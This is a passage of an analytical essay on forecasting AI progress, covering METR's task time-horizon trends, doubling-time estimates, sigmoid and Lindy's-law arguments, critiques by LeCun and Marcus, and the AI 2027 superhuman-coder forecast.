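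By late 2026, this set was also too easy to measure the leading models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This doubling time falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR gave in January, so it supports a fast pace since 2023 or 2024 but does not show a further speed-up during 2026.

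The new horizons are not directly comparable with the old ones, because the same model would probably have a shorter horizon on the new, harder tasks. The best model of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks. Combining that figure with November's 27 hours on the new tasks gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, but the harder tasks are a more likely explanation for this than a sharp slowdown in progress.

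Even so, AI that can complete a month-long task now looks much closer than it did in 2025. Going from 27 hours to 167, about a month of work, takes 2.6 doublings. AI would reach that length in about September 2027 if task length doubles every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 at the old rate of every seven months. Both dates are earlier than the original range.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. She describes what happened next in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The leading model on METR's tasks was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. The end of 2026 was 13 months after its release, so with a doubling time of *T* months:

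horizon = 5 hours × 2^(13/*T*)

Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the pace might have increased. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (trend from 2019 to 2025) | 18 hours |
| 5.7 months (implied by Cotra's median) | 24 hours |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, on the January 2026 tasks) | 41 hours |
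| 3.6 months (November 2026 report) | 61 hours |

Cotra had chosen a pace between the old one and the new one, as Todd did for benchmark scores. Two weeks after she made the forecast, METR published its revision, which had a faster recent trend.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The seven-month trend would have reached 12 hours in August. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that, of the 19 software tasks METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

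In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. A 3.6-month doubling time gives almost the same answer. Nearly 11 months of the year remained after the release of Opus 4.6, enough for three doublings, from 12 hours to 96. But if the true starting point could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, three doublings would give between 42 and 528 hours.

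November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but we can't tell from it which forecast was better. She was forecasting results on the older kind of task, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. Testing a forecast like this requires a set of tasks that will still be hard at the deadline.

### Why the slope steepened

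The faster trend began around the time of the first reasoning models. Developers produce these largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and says it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Programs score METR's original tasks, so reinforcement learning probably improves performance on them more than on most work.

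Kwa and colleagues attributed the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. If a system completes each step correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the system can complete, so the horizon can grow exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. A system that can notice and repair its own errors will be able to finish even longer tasks.

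Reinforcement learning seems to have sped up progress without causing a large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that before GPT-5's release he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 18 minutes. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster who expected more reinforcement learning to produce a leap would have been too optimistic.

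Other causes may have become important in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine data from OpenAI on the pretraining of 13 models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before most reinforcement learning begins. The logarithm of perplexity, the measure of prediction error described earlier, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. AI systems are also speeding up AI research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

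Some of the steepening may come from the test itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that METR's task set is effectively two tests, one of actions that take seconds and one of longer jobs. Scores began to rise faster at about the time models finished the short actions, roughly a quarter of the way through the set. Because small gains in reliability add up over the many steps of a longer job, steady improvement would look like acceleration once models reached those jobs.

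A separate benchmark gives some support to the fast recent pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates how long a set of machine-learning tasks would take humans, and finds that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is close to METR's doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. But the data start too late to show whether progress was slower before, and Lewis notes that WeirdML scores do not show the 2024 acceleration.

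Whether Lewis is right makes little difference to a forecast of next year's horizon. Models are now well into the longer tasks, so the recent slope is the better guide either way. His explanation matters more to anyone who takes the bend as a sign that progress will keep accelerating, because a bend caused by the test gives no reason to expect another.

### Few long tasks and wide error ranges

METR's estimates become less certain as models get closer to completing the longest tasks in its test. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but people had been timed on only five of them, and researchers estimated the length of the rest. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, so they probably inflate the horizons of the best models.

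Reasonable changes to the analysis also move the results a long way, as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12 hours |
| Capping all tasks at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in human times | about 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Leaving out tasks that METR had made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

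Counting the model's failures on very easy tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon to nine hours but almost doubles its 80% horizon, to over two hours. Those failures had flattened the fitted logistic curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, although their effect raises that suspicion. The model did especially well on a few public tasks that involve optimising a program, and METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

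The doubling time is much more stable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about four months.

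An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Software tasks and other work

Most of METR's tasks are software tasks, which a program can copy and reset thousands of times. This makes it easy to train AI on similar tasks. Horizons in other kinds of work can be far shorter. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a METR study in which horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were rising at similar rates.

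If the two trends stay parallel, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take about three to four years at a seven-month doubling time and under two years at 3.6 months. A forecaster who uses the software trend for all work will therefore be a few years too early, provided that every kind of work is on a similar trend. Nobody has shown this for physical work or for jobs that depend heavily on other people.

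Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an agreed test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while someone is working on it. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. This is some evidence that messiness lowers the horizon without changing how fast it grows, although even the messier tasks were tidy enough for a program to score.

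Naam disputes this reassuring view with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI's estimate of the 80% horizon on its real research work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam estimated that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

The 133-fold gap is probably exaggerated. The 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's capability scores, not measured by METR. Kinniment and colleagues found at most 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter. If the best model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it is about 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure. That is still a big gap, and if it keeps growing, the horizon is doubling more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, but four months of data from one company are too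 few to tell whether it will.

METR's November tests included some work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone using the 27-hour figure to forecast when AI will automate research has to allow separate time for progress on work that needs judgment.

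### Whether each doubling is an equal step

Drew Nguyen and Fithian explain why going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. They used the results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, separately from how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. A model that improves slightly can therefore go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks and appear to have made a huge advance.

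That may have contributed to the apparent speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Most of that tenfold rise fell within the easy stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their own estimates of ability in place of time horizons, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. The leading models' horizons are also well past 30 minutes, so the easy stretch no longer affects their progress.

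Lewis objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better. Treating hours as units of ability also leads to odd conclusions, though time horizons look more objective because hours are real units. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

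Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need for a problem grows exponentially as it gets harder for them, not because AI's ability grows exponentially. A doctoral student in mathematics might take an hour over an exam question that would take an amateur weeks of study, though few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at maths. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about 6% more of METR's tasks. If ability rises in proportion to that score, it has risen roughly linearly within each period, even though the horizon has grown exponentially.

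This is a good reason not to say that AI ability itself is growing exponentially. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast of when the horizon will reach a particular length. The exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but both versions of the chart reach 167 hours on the same day. The forecaster still has to assume that the line will stay straight, and no one has enough data on tasks much longer than 30 hours to know how much harder they are for AI.

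### When long tasks divide into short ones

Cotra suggests that very long tasks might be easier than their length implies. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the result of the last, but a team with a month-long project can write a plan, split the work into parts and build several of them at once. Cotra compares many large projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

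METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. But few year-long software projects are a single indivisible piece of work, so it is hard to find longer tasks that would extend the scale.

If every long project could be split into separate tasks of 80 hours or less, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, and others would carry it out. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially, and AI would be able to do projects that take months or years sooner than forecast, even if the forecast used the 3.6-month doubling time.

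Cotra doubts that dividing projects into smaller tasks would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding how the parts fit together. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed plans and records than human teams do.

One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person, so that work a team can share no longer counts as one long task. The two times have been similar for most of METR's tasks so far, but they could soon diverge. A project that would take one person two years and a team three months would count as a three-month task.

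The length of the tasks agents can complete already depends on the kind of project. By March 2026, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code written in C into instructions a computer can run. Either would take one person weeks or months. The agents' versions were imperfect, and both projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra thought agents had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work of that type, when METR's estimate for its more loosely specified tasks was 12 hours.

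## Forecasts that progress will stall without a new method

METR's forecasts, like Cotra's, assume that the time horizon will keep doubling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the doubling might be about to stop. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that the curve had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

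A sigmoid's turning point is halfway to its ceiling. METR had estimated horizons of 94 and 110 minutes for the best models of April and July 2025, so a turning point in June implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours.

### How well the sigmoid fitted

The data covered 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors in a model's horizon of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 minutes for the exponential.

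Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the few models with the longest horizons. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 210 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025 that passes through the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about six seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR's estimate for GPT-4 was about five minutes, so the curve is too low by a factor of more than 40. This error adds no more to the total squared error than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3% would.

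METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of 40 counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. The logarithm is the more natural choice for testing exponential growth, because exponential growth means that the horizon is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period of time.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the comparison of errors was unfair, since each curve had been chosen to minimise a different kind of error, and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. *Position*, a version for the machine learning conference ICML, has the much firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

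METR had published evidence against the sigmoid before the paper came out. On 19 December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of nearly five hours. The paper's list of models leaves that model out. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After correcting a mistake in its analysis in early March, it put that model's horizon at about 12 hours. By then METR had also enlarged its set of tasks, which raised the horizons of some 2025 models by up to about half. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by half as well puts it at about five hours. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, slightly above even the raised ceiling.

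Later models did better. In the spring, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, and judged it to be roughly on trend. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and called it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

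Astral Codex Ten ranks the June 2025 turning point first in a mock hall of fame for trends that people called sigmoid too early. The United Nations ranks third for repeatedly predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they then kept falling at the same pace. The fact that every exponential trend must end is no reason to expect one to end in the year when someone analyses it.

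Forecasters can also mistake a short plateau for a limit. Three OpenAI models released between December 2025 and March 2026 all had horizons of around six hours, but the company's GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 11 hours in June.

### What METR's data cannot show

The failure of one sigmoid does not prove that growth is exponential, since the early part of any sigmoid looks much the same.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* re-analysed METR's January 2026 data with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. All four shapes fitted the past data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on very long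 tasks.

| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

One reader objected that METR's data go back to 2019 and that the more exotic curves would fit the earlier years badly. The analyst added those years, and the four curves still scored about equally.

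The data can't show whether there is a ceiling, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown needs a reason other than the curve itself.

### When one method takes over from another

Ge and colleagues offered such a reason in a second model, which divides a language model's ability into two parts:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The base term stands for what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the reasoning term for what training in reasoning adds. Each term follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. The two parts multiply because reasoning greatly improves a strong model but does little for a weak one.

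Fitted to METR's results, the base sigmoid reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared. The reasoning sigmoid was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive, and reasoning then took over. The time horizon appeared to follow a single exponential throughout, although neither method's contribution did.

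In an invented example, three methods each eventually multiply the horizon by ten, along a steep sigmoid. They reach their turning points in years 2, 4 and 6, and each method has multiplied the horizon by 5.5 at its own turning point.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 55 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 550 |
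| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

From year 2 to year 6 the horizon grows tenfold every two years. A forecaster in year 6 who extends that trend expects 5,500 in year 8. The forecast is right if a fourth method arrives on schedule, but if none does, the horizon levels off at 1,000.

The paper proves a related result for any number of sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points. In this version all the components improve from the start, so growth is fastest then, slows each time a component levels off, and stops after the last one does. A fixed set of methods therefore cannot sustain exponential growth indefinitely. New methods have to arrive about as fast as the old ones level off, and Ge and colleagues read METR's trend line as a forecast that this will happen.

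This is the same idea as the envelope curve, and airspeed records stopped rising for the same reason. If a long trend has already continued through one change of method, that is some evidence that it can continue through another, though the two-part model includes only one such change.

The claim that base models had levelled off now looks weaker. Cotra and Denain's pretraining data show slow improvement between 2022 and early 2026, as the model would suggest, but the pace then rose about sevenfold. A method that seems to have stalled can start improving again if developers find a better way to use it.

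The second model is harder to test, because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July. After that it allowed little further growth, because the reasoning term had already reached half its ceiling in June and the base term was nearly flat. METR's original trend had reached about five hours by then, so the model's implied limit is somewhere near ten hours. METR's estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, was already above that in the spring. In November, according to Newsroom America, METR found that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially. The exact margin is uncertain because METR changed its tasks, but the second curve also seems to have been too low.

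### A slowdown with a cause

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January update, makes a more modest forecast based on developers' spending. It reports that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, by which time reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of the computing budget.

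The fast early growth in computing power for reinforcement learning is a one-off gain, because it comes from moving resources from other uses. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can raise that amount thirtyfold this way. Once the share is 50%, moving resources can at most double it, and any further growth has to come from a larger total budget.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still prove right. It is a better kind of forecast than one made by fitting a ceiling to the data, because anyone who knows how developers divide their computing power can check the reasoning before the trend slows.

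Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects that best suit reinforcement learning. If the gains from reinforcement learning run out, these trends should slow most. They are also the trends that forecasters most often extrapolate.

### The case against language models

Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether another breakthrough is coming. Some researchers say that human-level AI will require one because language models cannot reach that level, however far developers scale them up.

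Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best known of these forecasters. He thinks a system trained to predict words learns too little about how the physical world behaves, and he favours systems that learn, partly from video, to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to found a company that builds such systems.

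In talks in 2023 LeCun also gave a mathematical argument against language models. They produce text one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* fragments stays on course with probability:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each fragment has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of containing no errors. For 10,000 fragments, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that long answers were bound to go wrong and that only a major redesign could fix this.

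The formula is correct if errors are independent and cannot be corrected. METR's trend is almost a direct test of those assumptions, because long tasks require many actions in sequence. Models have since become more reliable at each step, and they have learned to notice mistakes and backtrack. Both improvements came from changes in how language models are trained. People could disagree about whether that counts as the redesign LeCun had in mind, but the models still generate text one token at a time.

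Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables as older AI programs did. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The title was plainly wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. But Marcus was mainly complaining about unreliability, and he has since argued that developers improved their models by letting them write and run code, which is a symbolic method.

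That defence has some merit, but it makes his claim hard to test. If every successful addition to a language model counts as a departure from language models, no amount of progress could refute the view that language models are not enough. Dreyfus's critics raised a similar objection to his claims about digital computers.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that LeCun and Marcus want different amounts of change. LeCun expects human-level AI to use deep learning without language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun's approach would discard about nine years of work, and Marcus's would go back further.

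In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, and the report appeared only six months after the first reasoning model.

Respondents could interpret "current approaches" in different ways. Someone who took it to mean larger models trained on more text could have answered "very unlikely", and the later success of reasoning models would support that answer. The survey also didn't ask how long the missing method would take to find. The 76% could include researchers who expect it in three years and others who expect it in fifty, and an extrapolation that assumes regular new methods is compatible with the first view but not the second.

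### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to both kinds of sceptic in May 2026. He first addresses people who say that the trend will soon level off but do not explain why. He proposes using Lindy's law when nothing else is known. This rule of thumb says that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose a trend will last *T* years in total, and someone comes across it at a random moment in its life, when it is *t* years old. The fraction *t*/*T* is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *x* more years if *T* is less than *t* + *x*, which means that the fraction is above *t*/(*t* + *x*). The chance of that is:

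*x*/(*t* + *x*)

Setting *x* equal to *t* gives 50%, so the median remaining life equals the present age. (Alexander describes this as the average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. That gives a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that it ends within two more years. He regards this as a starting point for anyone who treats AI as a mystery, and says that people who expect an earlier end should explain which part of the process will fail.

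The result depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Each date corresponds to a real trend. Someone who thinks reasoning models started a new trend gets a 50% chance that it ends by 2028, while someone who sees them as part of one long deep learning trend gets a chance of about one in nine. Ge and colleagues disagree with METR over the same question of whether 2024 belongs to the old trend.

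Forecasters also tend to ask about a trend when it is prominent or when they have heard that it is in trouble, rather than at random moments.

The rule also assumes that forecasters know nothing about a trend except how long it has lasted, which is rarely true. In 1965, airspeed records had been rising at their new, faster pace for nine years, so the rule gave even odds that this pace would last until 1974, but it had already ended. For AI, forecasters know roughly how much developers plan to spend and how many chips they can buy. Alexander reports that people who model scaling think it can continue at the present rate for another few years.

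Lindy's law is therefore most useful for correcting the inference that a trend is likely to end soon because all exponentials end. Under the law, that fact alone supports only a modest probability of an end in the next year or two, and any higher or lower estimate needs further evidence.

### How soon a replacement might come

In his second reply, Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that the sceptics are right and human-level AI needs a new method as important as the language model. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before the reply, so the median wait for something comparable is nine more years. The chance of it arriving within *x* years is *x*/(9 + *x*), which reaches 25% at three years. If the new method has to be as important as deep learning itself, which he dates from 2010, the chance reaches 25% at 16/3 years, or a little over five.

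Many people who think language models can reach human-level AI expect it in about three to five years. Alexander concludes that the need for a new method is no reason to stop worrying about the next decade.

His own list of landmarks shows how rough the rule is. It has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning. In 2009 the rule would have given a median wait of 42 years, but the next landmark came a year later. Any rule of this kind overestimates the wait just before an event, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that a median of nine years is highly uncertain in both directions.

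A long stall requires both that the present trend ends and that no replacement appears. By Alexander's figures, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22%, and the chance that no method as important as the transformer arrives within five years is 9/14, or 64%. The chance of both would be about 14% if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because laboratories whose models had stopped improving would look much harder for a replacement.

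Alexander expects companies to find a new method quickly if they need one. He thinks they pay little attention to alternatives because language models still improve with more computing power. If that stopped, he would expect a few months of confusion while companies tried existing ideas, before progress resumed. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use the data centres that now exist.

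This is the most speculative part of the argument, though it is plausible for a method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data. A method that had to learn from years of experience with robots, for example, would gain much less from the existing data centres. The estimate of "a few months" also assumes that one of the ideas already in circulation works. Machine translation also needed better methods after 1965, and finding them took decades, though there were far fewer researchers then and their computers were far less powerful.

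### A new method with little warning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also expects human-level AI to come from something other than language models. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he argues that this should make people more worried about a sudden change.

Byrnes thinks that the brain's main learning algorithm is probably simple enough for a small group to work out, and that computers are already powerful enough to run it. Until the group got the algorithm working, their work would look like one more obscure project with poor results. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superhuman ability might take no more than about 30 person-years of research, which a team of 30 could do in a year.

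If Byrnes is right, a plateau in METR's chart would not show how close the new method was. Similarly, speed records for ships crossing the Atlantic could not have been used to predict aircraft, but someone in 1910 could look up how far aircraft had flown. Byrnes expects no such public record of progress toward the new method, because the important progress would be in understanding an algorithm.

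The history of AI gives Byrnes's view only limited support. Neither of the AI trends that AI Impacts examined contained a jump of ten years or more. The transformer and reasoning models both brought large gains, but over several generations of products that anyone could test. Byrnes can answer that these were improvements to a known approach and that his case has no precedent. That may be true, but his estimate of 30 person-years then rests on a theory of the brain that nobody has confirmed.

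### Whether anyone can date an invention

Some philosophers have argued that such forecasts are impossible in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, because a successful prediction would mean they already knew it.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and by then has invented the wheel instead of predicting it.

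The argument holds for the content of a radically new idea. Anyone who had predicted the transformer in 2012 in enough detail for others to build one would have invented it. So nobody can now list the new methods that would keep METR's trend going after current methods stop yielding progress, and the lack of such a list is not evidence that no new methods will appear.

Forecasters can predict when an invention will arrive without knowing how it will work. A Stone Age forecaster with no idea of a wheel could say that someone will soon find an easier way to move heavy loads, and could even be right about when. Forecasters who extrapolate trends in the cost of solar panels or the efficiency of algorithms routinely predict the combined effect of many inventions without describing any of them, and the record of cost forecasts shows that this can work.

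Extrapolation works because it averages over many inventions, none of which matters much alone. When the goal depends on one particular idea, forecasters can use only the rate at which comparable ideas have appeared, and for methods as important as the transformer, that rate comes from two or three cases.

Such a rate still gives a distribution of arrival dates. If the replacement must be as important as the transformer, the formula gives a 10% chance of it within one year, 25% within three, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. Counting from 2026, the middle half of the distribution runs from 2029 to 2053. That range is too wide to plan a product around, but the distribution does rule out confidence that a replacement is either imminent or far off.

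People who say the missing method is decades away are also forecasting the growth of knowledge, so Popper's argument applies to them too. They cannot judge how hard the idea will be to find by examining it, because nobody has had it yet.

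## AI 2027 and forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, they can help develop new methods that speed up further progress. Extending a trend at its past rate will then give too late a date, even if no person has another idea as important as the transformer. The best-known forecast built on this feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

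The AI 2027 team regarded its scenario as a fast case. *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of the authors published on Astral Codex Ten, explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an "intelligence explosion", but his median had moved to 2028 while the team was working. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

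Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

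The simpler forecasting method in AI 2027 extrapolates METR's time horizon. In March 2025 the best public model could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes 80% of the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of 10 working years on METR's kind of task, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real projects timed with the best engineers. He presumably set the figure for METR's tasks higher because they are tidier and the people METR times are slower. Jurkovic's threshold was only 1.5 months.

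A working year is 2,000 hours, so 10 years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic put the doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 3.5 months for the period since 2024. At a steady 4.5 months, 16.3 doublings take 73 months, until April 2031. They added about four months for the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release.

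Yet Lifland's median from this method was August 2027. Most of the difference comes from assuming that doubling times get shorter by themselves and that AI speeds up the research.

Lifland gave more weight to another method, which starts when AI nearly reaches the maximum score on RE-Bench and adds the time needed to get from there to real work. His median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 7 for cost and speed, and smaller amounts for other gaps. They add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters' estimates for the same gaps added up to about 75 months, largely because they expected much more trouble with feedback and with problems nobody had listed.

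### Doublings that get shorter

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the time horizon would grow superexponentially even without AI's help in research. In those simulations, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the previous one, then *n* doublings take:

*T*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches *T*/(1 − *r*). With a first doubling of 4 months and *r* = 0.9, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. If the first doubling starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028.

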